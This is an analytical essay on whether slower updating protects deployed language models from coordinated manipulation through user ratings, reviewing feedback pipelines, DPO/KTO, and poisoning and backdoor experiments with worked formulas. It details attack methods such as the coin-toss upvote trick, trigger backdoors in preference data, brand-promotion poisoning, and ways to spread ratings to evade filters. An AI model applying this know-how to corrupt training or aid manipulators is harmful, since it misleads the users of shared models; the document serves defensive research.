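# Slow updating from user feedback as a defence against coordinated manipulation of deployed models

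## How does user feedback change a deployed model, and what makes the change slow?

A large language model learns from a large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing, and companies adapt such models into chatbots and coding assistants. Some companies continue to adapt them after release by recording how people react to the answers and using those reactions to train the next version, which then serves everyone. A person who presses a thumbs-up button therefore has a small influence on what strangers will read later, and a group that coordinates to press it on answers its members don't think are good may have a larger influence.

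One possible defence is inertia, meaning any property of the update rule that makes a deployed model change slowly in response to new feedback. Inertia also delays changes that honest users want, and the gap between the model and what those users want is called the tracking lag. No published experiment appears to have varied a language model's update speed while a coordinated group gave it misleading ratings. Any judgement of inertia therefore rests on indirect evidence, mostly poisoning experiments that did not vary the update speed and theory about simpler learners.

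### From a click to a release

Meta's chatbot is a well-documented example. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a heart emoji that users can add to an answer by holding a finger on it. The system stores up to ten turns of the conversation, the answer, and a label of 1 if the answer got a heart or 0 if it did not. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the researchers raised the share of hearts to 10% in a sample of a million examples. They used these examples to train a smaller model to estimate how likely an answer is to get a heart. This is called a reward model. It takes a conversation and an answer and returns a score, which is used in place of a human rating during training.

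The chatbot then wrote four candidate answers at a time, and training pushed it towards the one with the best score. That score combined a helpfulness reward model weighted at 0.7, a safety reward model weighted at 0.3, and the heart score, which was weighted at 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving each new version to randomly chosen users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower heart weight and by 28% with the higher one.

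The coalition share, α, is the fraction of the feedback in a training round that comes from the coordinated group. Because ratings are scarce, α can be far larger than the group's share of users. Suppose ordinary users put a heart on one message in a thousand. A group that sends one in a thousand of all messages and puts a heart on every answer it gets then supplies about half of all hearts, before any filtering.

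The amount of filtering varies, even within one company. Han and colleagues tried removing examples in which users rewarded unsafe answers, but gained little. They decided to keep adversarial examples in the data and let the safety reward counteract them. Another Meta team, which builds role-playing characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, filters more heavily. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team removes conversations that fail privacy and safety checks, prunes near-duplicate prompts, and limits each character to 3% of the conversations. Because that cap applies to characters rather than users, a group could presumably avoid it by spreading its conversations over many characters. The team also found users' reactions noisy. It takes its main reward signal from trained annotators and kept only two of the user reactions it tried, which help select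 training examples.

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives deliberately, such as a heart, a thumbs up or down, a written comment or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the company interprets as a judgement. Nie and colleagues record whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes a code editor, track whether the model's edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up (*Improving Composer through real-time RL*). Implicit signals probably take more work to fake than a click, but a group willing to act out whole conversations could still do it.

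Ratings can affect the decision to release a model as well as its training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes thumbs data as a reward signal in training and as one of the measures in small A/B tests before launch. Han and colleagues suggest blocking any release that the heart model scores worse than its predecessor, because the heart model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users actually gave across ten versions. Under that rule, a group that had skewed the heart model would also have skewed the release check.

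### Reward models, DPO and KTO

Preference tuning is training that makes favourably rated answers more likely and unfavourably rated ones less likely. Nearly all forms of it use a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the language model, usually from before the tuning began.

The oldest of the common methods goes through a reward model. Where the feedback consists of comparisons, developers usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores r:

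P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Developers fit the reward model to the recorded choices, then train the language model to earn a high score minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently the new model and the reference model spread probability over possible answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and a language model that moves too far from them will earn high scores for bad text.

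Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It takes pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one and lowering that of the other. The adjustment is larger when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. The loss measures how much more probable each answer has become relative to the reference model, so the language model in effect serves as its own reward function.

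DPO needs pairs of answers, but most users never compare answers. KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) learns from single answers marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Like DPO, it measures how far an answer's probability has risen above the reference model's, but it subtracts an estimate of how far the whole model has drifted, so that a general shift in probabilities isn't rewarded. The resulting value levels off at both ends, so an answer that is already very likely or very unlikely under the model has almost no effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this gives some protection against mislabelled data. But they also advise giving the rarer label more weight. If there are ten thumbs down for every thumbs up, each thumbs up should count ten to fifteen times as much. This is sensible for honest data, but, like the enrichment of hearts at Meta, it also increases the effect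 of each dishonest click on the rarer button.

### Seven ways to slow the change

Developers have adopted most of the following measures to keep training stable, and their current settings don't indicate what would stop a hostile group.

- A smaller step size slows the movement in each round. The step size, η, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a new round of feedback gets against the model's present state: new state = (1 − η) × old state + η × the state that the new round alone would produce. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, try a version of this, in which each round starts from a blend of the previous round's starting point and its result.
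- A longer release interval delays the moment at which users meet a change. Cursor can release a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in about a year.
- Averaging over a longer history weakens the most recent signal. Wolf and colleagues average the reward models from all rounds so far, and Nie and colleagues use as their reference model a moving average of earlier versions, in which old ones fade gradually.
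- Mixing in old data dilutes the new ratings. Anthropic did this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and Meta kept 1.5 million older comparisons in the mixture throughout the training of Llama 2, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Against a stock of that size, 50,000 new comparisons make up about 3% of the total.
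- An anchor penalises the model for leaving a fixed reference model or dataset. It limits distance. The KL penalty is the usual example.
- A cap on change per release limits how much one version may differ from the last. Nie and colleagues want their reward model to prefer the new version's answers less than 65% of the time. They set the limit after a version that reached 70.7% on user traffic and then did worse with real users, whose engagement depth fell by 2.9%.
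- A threshold holds everything still until the evidence crosses a line. The release check that Han and colleagues propose is a threshold on predicted quality. One aimed at manipulation would more likely count independent raters.

These are not equivalent, and calling them all "slow" hides the differences. A long release interval does not by itself limit the size of a change, since a company can use six months of ratings in a single update. A threshold does not make change gradual, because the group has no effect until it crosses the threshold, and then the whole change may go through at once. Clipping, a standard part of the reinforcement learning algorithms used here, limits individual training steps but does not cap the change per release, because a release contains thousands of steps.

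The difference between speed and distance is the one that matters most for what follows. If a group keeps up the same pressure and honest feedback does not oppose it, a model with a small step size arrives where a fast one would have arrived, only later. At η = 0.1 it has covered half the way after about seven rounds. An anchor works differently. Take a prompt with two possible answers, A and B, where a fraction p of the comparisons favours A. From the analysis of conflicting preferences by Ethayarajh and colleagues it follows that DPO, if training runs to its optimum, multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by

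(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With p = 0.6, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25 when β = 0.5 and by a factor of about 58 when β = 0.1. The formula does not depend on the number of rounds, so more rounds with the same split do not move the model any further as long as the reference model stays fixed. If the company replaces the reference model with its latest release (re-anchoring), the model can move the permitted distance again from its new position.

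An anchor can be very loose, as the factor of 58 shows. The factor also grows without bound as p approaches 1, as happens on an obscure question that nobody outside the group rates. In that case the formula sets no limit, and only the small step taken in a short training run limits how far the model moves.

Wolf and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the choice among these options matters. They ran four rounds of preference tuning on a small model of 410 million parameters, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. Training on the data from all rounds gave much better results than the alternatives. Restarting each round from the original model was robust but limited how far the model could improve. Models that started wholly or partly from the previous round's result often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, where a model earns high scores without giving better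 answers. The simulated raters were honest, so the experiment did not test manipulation, but I would be surprised if errors introduced by a hostile group were easier to correct than accidental ones.

### Who the manipulator is

The relevant attacker here has only an ordinary account. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) describe a user who chooses the prompt and the rating, while the model writes the answer. Because the user can't upvote a falsehood the model never produces, they ask the model to flip a coin and reply with a true sentence on heads and a false one on tails. The user then upvotes the false sentence whenever it appears. GPT-5, which the researchers used only to test this step, produced the planted sentence in 43% of trials. The attacker wants the two sentences to appear about equally often, because there would be nothing to upvote if the model never wrote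 the false one, and the upvotes would teach it little if it always did. Hillel and colleagues report that upvotes gathered this way can alter the facts a model states and the code it writes.

Coordinated manipulation is feedback given by a group with a common goal, through the same buttons that honest users have. A group can submit more ratings than one person, from many accounts and on prompts phrased in many ways, which should make per-account limits and duplicate removal less effective. It can concentrate its ratings in a short time (a burst attack) or spread them over many rounds, with each contribution too small to stand out (a patient attack). In either case, the training data contain a prompt, an answer and a label but no record of motive, so coordinated ratings can look identical to those from people who sincerely like the same kind of answer.

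This attacker is weaker than the one in much of the earlier research on preference-data poisoning, the insertion of misleading ratings or comparisons into the tuning data. Hillel and colleagues point out that those studies typically let the attacker write both the question and the answer. Slower learning from feedback would not hinder web-data poisoning, in which someone plants text on pages that a developer later collects for the model's initial training, because that attacker needs no account and gives no ratings. It also does not affect a chatbot's memory, the notes that some products keep about a user and supply to the model in that user's later conversations. Someone who fills that memory with falsehoods changes their own conversations but not the model that everyone else uses.

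## How far can misleading ratings move a language model?

Misleading ratings have strongly changed which statement small models pick in multiple-choice tests, but have had much less effect on what the models write in open-ended answers. The results also depend on whether the attacker could write the answers or only rate them.

### Two hundred ratings among two thousand

Hillel and colleagues tested their coin-toss attack mostly on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B, a model of the same size. When asked to toss the coin, Zephyr wrote the false sentence in 68% of samples and Qwen in 47%, so a real user would have had many chances to upvote it. The researchers used KTO to train the model on 200 simulated examples of the attack mixed with 1,800 examples from a public set of rated answers, which stood in for honest feedback.

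Afterwards they asked about the planted content without mentioning a coin. The multiple-choice test offered a sound option and a planted one. In the open-ended test, GPT-4o judged whether the model's answer showed signs of the planted content.

| What the 200 examples promoted | Multiple-choice: planted option chosen | Open-ended: planted content appears |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 51% to 65% (5% before) | No clear effect |
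| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animals, with DPO instead of KTO | 11% | 5% |
| Invented animals, with false answers to the plain question put directly into the data | 97% | 93% |

On invented animals, the model chose the false statement 51% of the time, up from 5%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model no longer preferred either statement, but it had not adopted the false one. Its scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so it was not generally confused. A company that checked only such scores would have missed the shift.

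The attack works because training adjusts weights the model uses for every prompt. Making the false sentence more likely after the coin-toss request also makes it somewhat more likely after similar prompts, including the plain question. The 65% figure came from a version in which the simulated user added the plain question to the request. Without that addition, the figure was 51%. Honest ratings on other subjects seem to do little to undo the change. Hillel and colleagues hypothesise that this is because the misleading examples all push the weights the same way, while the honest ones push in unrelated directions.

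Misleading ratings had a much weaker effect on open-ended answers. For invented animals and financial news, the model went back to what it had learned before the attack, even when 40% of the 5,000 examples were misleading. Planted content appeared in 16% of answers only in a preliminary run where 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were misleading. Few groups could supply half the feedback a large company trains on, although they might manage it for a rarely used feedback button.

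The last row of the table helps to explain the weakness. When the researchers put false answers to the plain question directly into the training data, 200 examples were enough to reach 93% in the open-ended test. Preference tuning can therefore teach a small model a new falsehood quite easily. The main failure was in the transfer from the coin-toss request to an ordinary conversation.

Insecure code was an exception. The planted code turns off the check on a website's security certificate, a shortcut the model had presumably already learned in its original training. Hillel and colleagues conclude that ratings can more easily make a model favour something it already does than introduce a new claim that contradicts what it has learned. If so, a group would have more success promoting a careless coding habit, a brand or a political slant than an invented animal.

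They describe the DPO results as comparable to those with KTO, but 11% is far below 51% or more. Their wording also doesn't make clear whether 11% is the rate after training or the increase from the rate before it. The anchor probably doesn't explain the difference, because it sets no fixed limit on how far the model can move on a question that only the group rates. Poor transfer or too little training seems more likely. Whatever the cause, one small test is weak evidence that DPO protects a model.

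Hillel and colleagues did not test whether slower learning would have helped. For the multiple-choice tests, they used a learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, of 0.0001 and one pass through the data. For the open-ended tests, they used 0.00002 and three passes, to keep the model from collapsing. Slower learning may therefore explain some of the weakness in the open-ended tests, but probably not all of it, since insecure code reached 60% and the direct examples 93%, apparently at the same lower rate. They kept β, the strength of the KTO anchor, at 0.1.

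### Attacks through a reward model

Two earlier studies attacked preference tuning that goes through a reward model.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular word, called the trigger. They altered part of a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic to simulate an annotator who adds the trigger to harmful requests and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. After they altered 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave the safer answer the higher score only 43% of the time when the trigger was present, down from 73%.

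The language model was harder to corrupt, and stayed safe until about 5% of the comparisons, or some 2,100, were altered. A reward model that favours harmful answers has little effect if the language model hardly ever writes one, a problem the coin toss avoids.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) had more success with a more powerful attacker. They wanted the model to mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or Planned Parenthood, favourably or unfavourably. They used another language model to write suitable answers and added these to two public datasets, where they made up 1% to 5% of the comparisons. They also added some to the example answers that the language model learned to imitate before the reward-based training. A user who can only rate answers cannot add their own to the comparisons or the examples.

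In each round of training, the language model wrote 32 answers to every prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the language model learned to imitate it. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the wanted mentions increased over the rounds and appeared in at least 10% of answers after three rounds. By that standard, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. On one dataset, each of the six names with a favourable slant appeared in at least 95% of answers, including answers to unrelated prompts. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they stayed at 3% or below.

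The researchers added the misleading comparisons only once, at the start, but the effect kept growing as they trained the language model against the same corrupted reward model. In most cases a single round doubled the number of wanted mentions. A company that updates slowly, in many small rounds, but keeps the same reward model could therefore steadily increase the effect of one successful attack.

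A more recent experiment produced a similar effect without any dishonest rater. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a model whose answers were better when they contained the word "AI". GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, preferred the better answers, and the reward model learned to favour the word along with the quality. Preference tuning then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to nearly 100%. The researchers also mixed such comparisons into an ordinary dataset, and the bias grew when these made up 5% of the data but not 3%.

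A group could exploit the same weakness by upvoting only good answers that also carry its message. Each rating would look reasonable, and many would match an honest user's choice. This would be slower than upvoting everything that suits the group, but much harder to recognise.

### Does the number of misleading ratings matter, or their share?

Suppose a company collects ten times as many honest ratings while a coordinated group submits the same number of misleading ones. If the group's influence depends on its share of the data, that influence should shrink to roughly a tenth, but if it depends on the number of misleading ratings, the additional honest ratings won't reduce it.

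Hillel and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility. Their model chose false financial news 34% of the time without an attack, and 81% of the time with 200 misleading examples among 2,000. With 100 misleading examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the misleading share fell from 10% to 1%, but the model still chose false news 73% of the time.

The largest experiments on this question tested planted documents rather than ratings. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added documents to the text from which models first learn language, so that the models would produce gibberish in response to a trigger. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. In every case 250 planted documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were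 trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The number of planted examples needed changed little as the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In a similar test on GPT-3.5-turbo, where the trigger made the model answer in German, 50 to 90 planted examples gave a success rate above 80% at every dataset size.

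These numbers are hard to apply directly to user feedback, because the attacker wrote the answers and the planted behaviour appeared only after a rare trigger that honest data never contained. A group of raters, by contrast, usually wants to change the answer to a question that other people will ask. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

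Rando and Tramèr reached the opposite conclusion, that the share of altered comparisons matters more than their number. In their experiment, an attack that altered 3% of the comparisons failed after one pass through the data. It worked after two passes, but less well than a 5% attack did after one. Two passes at 3% show the model more altered prompts than one pass at 5%, so the number of exposures can't explain the difference. But a model probably learns less from seeing the same prompt twice than from seeing two different ones. Rando and Tramèr also never changed the size of the dataset, so the number of different altered comparisons always rose with their share, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

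Part of the disagreement may come from treating all honest data as equivalent. In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues always included as many harmful requests with refusals as with planted answers. Half of the relevant examples were therefore misleading, however much unrelated material they added. The ordinary ratings that Hillel and colleagues used presumably contained nothing about their invented animals either. Both results show that unrelated honest data gives little protection, but they leave open what happens when honest users rate the same question the other way.

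Such opposing data is probably much more effective at removing a backdoor than unrelated clean data. After planting the German-language trigger in GPT-3.5-turbo, Souly and colleagues trained the model on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these brought the attack's success rate below 30%. Training the attacked Llama model on unrelated clean data also weakened its backdoor, but it took 100,000 examples to bring the success rate close to zero. The models and the planted behaviours differed, so the ratio between the two figures is only a rough measure, but the difference is very large.

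The effect of misleading ratings probably depends little on their share of the whole dataset, but it may depend heavily on their share of the feedback on a particular question. The formula for DPO supports this, because it contains only the fraction of comparisons that favour one answer on a given prompt. Thousands of honest users would probably oppose a group that tried to change what a model writes about a famous politician. The same number of misleading ratings about a local candidate, a new food supplement or a little-used piece of software might meet no opposition.

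### What happens when the model learns more slowly

A side experiment by Souly and colleagues is the closest thing to a direct test of inertia. OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets customers multiply the standard learning rate by a number they choose. With 1,000 training examples and the German-language trigger, the attack needed 20 planted examples to pass an 80% success rate at a multiplier of 16, and 90 at a multiplier of 1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also needed more planted examples at lower learning rates.

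Slower learning made the attack harder, but not in proportion to the slowdown. Reducing the learning rate by a factor of 16 multiplied the number of planted examples the attacker needed by 4.5. A proportional increase would have brought the number to 320. In this comparison, Souly and colleagues measured only the attack and not how well the model learned from the clean examples, so the lower rate may have hindered honest learning as much as it hindered the attack, or more.

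They also tried a learning rate that fell steadily during training, which is common practice. Planted examples that all came at the end then had much less effect, because the steps had become so small. At a constant rate, 100 or more planted examples at the end had worked very well. When the planted examples were spread evenly through the data, the falling rate made little difference. Developers usually shuffle their data before training, which spreads out a group's ratings even if they all arrived on the same afternoon.

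Models learn from batches of examples and adjust their weights once per batch. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more planted examples when those examples were concentrated in fewer batches. They suspect that the number of successive adjustments matters as well as the number of examples. This would favour a group that spreads its planted examples across more batches, although the researchers saw the effect only when planted examples made up a large part of a batch.

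The best evidence on whether slower updating protects a language model from misleading ratings, as opposed to planted answers, is Rando and Tramèr's comparison of one training pass with two. With the same 3% of comparisons altered, the model was safe after one pass but not after two. This is only one case, with a fixed dataset and a single round of training, whereas a deployed model goes through further rounds with new ratings.

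None of the experiments described here varied the step size, anchor strength or release interval across successive releases while a group kept submitting misleading ratings. None supplied new misleading ratings in each of several rounds, and none corrupted the ratings of a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Larger models were no safer within the tested range, and Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

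Hahm and colleagues collected new comparisons over five rounds, each time from the best model of the previous round. They added these to the old ones, trained a new reward model and restarted training from the original language model. The preference for the word "AI" grew quickly in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and only slightly in the fifth. By then nearly all answers contained the word, so a typical new comparison was between two answers that both had it, and it no longer earned a reward. The quality of the answers also improved more slowly in the fifth round. These raters had no interest in keeping the word, but a hostile group could look for prompts where only some of the model's answers contained it.

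### Waiting longer between releases

If an attack's success depends on the number of misleading ratings rather than their share, waiting longer between releases doesn't dilute the attack and may strengthen it. This is an inference from experiments with a single round of training. Suppose a company receives 2,000 ratings a day and a group supplies 0.5% of them, or ten a day. A weekly release would then include 70 misleading ratings and a quarterly one about 900. Only the quarterly release exceeds the 100 that were enough in the test with financial news.

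The conclusion depends on the company using everything it collects. If it draws a sample of fixed size for each release, waiting does not increase the number of misleading examples. But the sample would have to be quite small to give much protection by itself. Han and colleagues trained their heart model at Meta on a million examples, so a group that supplied 0.5% of them would have contributed 5,000.

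In a burst attack, the group submits a fixed number of misleading ratings and then stops. Waiting to update the model brings in no more misleading ratings, but the honest ones that arrive in the meantime help only if enough of them concern the same question.

Releasing models more often does not solve the problem either. Seventy misleading ratings a week may be too few to change one release, but they add up if the company keeps old ratings in its training mixture. If it discards them, later honest feedback has to remove any effect they had. In the Llama experiment, removing such an effect took up to 100,000 unrelated clean examples, or about seven weeks of feedback at 2,000 ratings a day. Nobody has shown that the effects of misleading ratings fade at the same rate, but if they do, a patient group would have plenty of time to add new ones.

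A longer interval between releases probably does help in one respect. The coin toss is a poor way to change ordinary conversations, but a group needs it only while the model never gives the false answer by itself. Once a release gives that answer to the plain question even occasionally, the group can ask the plain question and upvote the false answers. These examples would resemble the direct ones that led to 93% in the open-ended test. Each release would then give the group better material for influencing the next, and a company that releases a new version every few hours would give the group far more chances to do this than one that releases twice a year.

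## What does a slower update do to a coordinated push?

A small step size delays the effect of a sustained push but does not by itself reduce the final effect. A short calculation illustrates how long the delay lasts and when it limits the harm. It simplifies by treating the model as a single number and training as taking an average.

### A model reduced to one number

Let θ be the share of answers in which a chatbot recommends a particular brand to people who ask for advice. In each round the company works out r(t), the average share that the raters ask for, and moves the chatbot part of the way towards it:

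θ(t+1) = (1 − η) θ(t) + η r(t)

Honest raters want an average share of μ, and the chatbot starts there. A coordinated group then begins to supply a fraction α of the feedback and always reports b. The average becomes (1 − α)μ + αb, which equals μ + α(b − μ). Each round closes a fraction η of the gap between the chatbot and this new target, so after n rounds a fraction (1 − η)^n of the gap remains. By then the group has shifted the chatbot by

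α(b − μ) × (1 − (1 − η)^n)

With enough rounds, the second factor approaches 1 and the shift approaches α(b − μ). This limit depends only on the group's share of the feedback, α, and on how far the group's ratings lie from the honest average, b − μ. The step size η determines how long the shift takes to approach the limit.

Suppose honest raters want the brand in 20% of answers (μ = 0.2), while a group that gives a tenth of the feedback (α = 0.1) wants it in all of them (b = 1). The limit on the shift is then 0.08, which would take the brand from 20% of answers to 28%.

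| Rounds of pressure | Shift at η = 0.5 | Shift at η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 0.080 | 0.051 |
| 45 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

The slow setting helps only at first. After five rounds, the shift is less than a quarter of what it is at the fast setting, but after 100 rounds there is no difference. The group can reach the same shift just by continuing, without adapting to the update rule or even knowing it.

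The same formula applies when honest users change their minds. The chatbot moves 90% of the way to their new view in four rounds at η = 0.5 and in 45 rounds at η = 0.05. At Cursor's fastest release pace, 45 rounds take a little over nine days, while at the pace of GPT-4o's major updates they would take nine years.

The limit of 0.08 assumes that honest people rate the same question. If only the group rates it, α is 1 and the limit is 0.8, the whole distance from 0.2 to 1. The slow chatbot would then move by 0.18 after five rounds and 0.72 after 45.

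Averaging all rounds equally gives a similar result. If T honest rounds came before the push, the shift after n rounds is α(b − μ) × n/(T + n). With T = 100, five rounds of pressure move the chatbot by 0.004, and 100 rounds move it by 0.04. The limit is still 0.08. But an honest change needs 900 rounds to get 90% of the way, and the wait grows as the system ages.

### One round of misleading ratings

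A burst attack gives a different picture. Suppose the group rates in one round and then stops. The shift is greatest immediately afterwards, at ηα(b − μ), which is 0.04 for the fast chatbot and 0.004 for the slow one. Honest feedback then removes a fraction η of the remaining shift in each round. Adding up the shift over all rounds gives

ηα(b − μ) × (1 + (1 − η) + (1 − η)² + …) = α(b − μ)

because the series in brackets sums to 1/η. The total is 0.08 at either setting. The slow chatbot never moves far, but it takes longer to recover, and from the fourth round after the peak it is further off than the fast one. If equally many people ask for advice in every round, the group gains the same number of additional recommendations from both.

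Whether slow updating helps against a burst therefore depends on how harm grows with displacement. If harm is proportional to displacement, the total harm is the same at both settings. If harm grows with the square of the displacement, the total is proportional to η/(2 − η), and the slow setting reduces it by a factor of 13. Harm might grow this way if people can correct an occasional bad answer from other sources but lose that ability once bad answers become common.

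Harm can also start only once the shift passes a threshold. For example, if a chatbot always gives its most probable answer, users see no change until the planted answer becomes more probable than the sound one. If the threshold is a shift of 0.03, a single burst pushes the fast chatbot past it and leaves the slow one well below. A group that keeps up the pressure pushes the slow chatbot past it in the tenth round. The slower update therefore gives the company nine more rounds to notice the attack, which helps only if someone is monitoring the chatbot.

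A slower update makes a burst more harmful when a small displacement is enough to cause most of the damage, as when a journalist needs only one embarrassing answer for a story. In such cases, a slight displacement that lasts a long time does more harm than a large one that ends quickly. If harm is proportional to the square root of displacement, the total is about 3.7 times as large at η = 0.05 as at η = 0.5.

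The recovery also depends on honest feedback about the same question. If honest ratings on it arrive only every tenth round, each stage of the recovery lasts ten times as long, and the summed effect is ten times as large at any step size. If they never arrive, the rule never moves the chatbot back. In that case, a smaller step does reduce the damage in any given period, because the chatbot stays where the burst left it.

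### Lag and noise

Honest preferences rarely jump once and then stay put. Suppose instead that they drift by v in each round. In every round the gap between what honest users want and what the chatbot does grows by v and shrinks by a fraction η. It stops changing when these two effects balance, at

tracking lag = v/η

The chatbot is then 1/η rounds behind its users, which is two rounds at η = 0.5 and 20 at η = 0.05. In the example, the group could never move the chatbot by more than 0.08. At η = 0.05, the lag alone causes a larger error than this if honest users' preferences drift by more than 0.004 per round.

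The benefit of a small step is less noise. Different people happen to rate in different rounds, so the average r(t) varies by chance. If its variance is s², then the variance V of the chatbot's position satisfies V = (1 − η)²V + η²s² once it has settled, which gives

V = s² × η/(2 − η)

The variance is s²/3 at η = 0.5 and s²/39 at η = 0.05. Averaging reduces chance variation because errors from many rounds cancel out, but the group's ratings all err in the same direction, so they don't cancel. This is the main reason a setting that works well on noisy honest feedback can fail against coordination.

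A slower update makes a sustained push easier to see because the chatbot's behaviour normally varies less. With s = 0.1, a shift of 0.08 is about 1.4 standard deviations of the fast chatbot's normal variation and five of the slow one's. A burst becomes harder to see, since its peak falls from 0.7 standard deviations at the fast setting to 0.25 at the slow one. A company should therefore look for bursts in the incoming ratings rather than in the chatbot's behaviour.

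The best step size for honest feedback depends on both lag and noise. With v = 0.001 and s = 0.1, the squared lag plus the variance is smallest at η ≈ 0.07. A sustained push adds a constant error that no choice of η removes. If the group pushes against the direction in which honest users are moving, this error adds to the lag and raises the best step size to about 0.17, so a persistent group is then a reason to update faster.

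### Speed and distance

None of these results includes an anchor. An appendix to *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) gives the exact solution for a language model trained to the best trade-off between reward and the anchor's penalty. The new probability of each answer is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the anchor. If one answer's reward exceeds another's by Δr, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by exp(Δr/β), which raises the log-odds by Δr/β.

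If the reference model gives an answer 1% of the time and that answer's reward advantage over the alternatives is Δr/β = 0.5, the update multiplies its odds of 1 to 99 by 1.65. The answer then appears 1.6% of the time. Further rounds leave it at 1.6% as long as the rewards and the reference model stay the same.

If the company re-anchors, the odds rise by the same factor with each release. After ten releases, they have risen by a total factor of exp(5), or about 148.

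| Releases under the same pressure | Fixed anchor | Re-anchoring at every release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 11% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 60% |
| 15 | 1.6% | 95% |

The push needs only a slight majority in the comparisons. By the DPO formula given earlier, with β = 0.1, a split of 51.25% to 48.75% is enough to make Δr/β equal to 0.5. The early releases also look harmless. The first adds 0.6 percentage points and the tenth adds 12, so a company that compares each version only with the one before would notice little until the answer was already common. A cap on change per release has the same weakness, because it limits each change but not the total.

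*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives that repeatedly resetting the reference model weakens the anchor in proportion to the number of resets. After ten resets, the best solution is the same as with a fixed anchor a tenth as strong. Guarantees can weaken similarly. In *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024), the proven upper bound on the KL divergence from the original model grows in proportion to the number of updates. The model may not drift as far as the bound allows, but a bound that grows without end gives a company little assurance after many releases.

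A reference model that is updated slowly, like the moving average that Nie and colleagues use, only postpones the problem. If the newest version had a weight of, say, 10% in the average, the reference would move by a tenth of the permitted distance with each release, and the answer that started at 1% would reach 60% after about 90 releases instead of ten. Any weight above zero eventually gives the same result.

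#### Why developers move the anchor

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) names InstructGPT and Claude as examples of models trained with a fixed anchor. Companies decide separately whether to keep the same reference model from one release to the next, and there are good reasons to change it.

A fixed anchor eventually stops useful learning too. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long training run on reasoning tasks in which the penalty increasingly dominated the training signal and the updates shrank. The developers therefore periodically replaced the reference model with a recent snapshot, and the model continued to improve. Ackermann and colleagues also see resets as a protection against reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its reward. They found that resets led the model to solutions where the reward model was more accurate, and that this improved results on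 a summarisation task.

They argue that accidental errors tend to be narrow peaks in the reward, such as an odd format that a judge happens to overrate, and that resets favour broad, flat solutions. They do not claim that the method avoids regions that are flat but wrong. A group that upvotes the same message in many forms and on many prompts might produce such a region. The resets would then remove the anchor's limit without protecting the model in its place. Nobody appears to have tested this.

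The choice between a fixed and an updated reference model can also depend on the task. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats the reference model as a setting that developers can use to control how far training goes. A reference fixed at the start limits how far the model can move from it, which helps preserve skills that the new data do not cover. An updated reference allows larger gains on the task. Those gains may be worth the risk in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but public ratings offer no such check.

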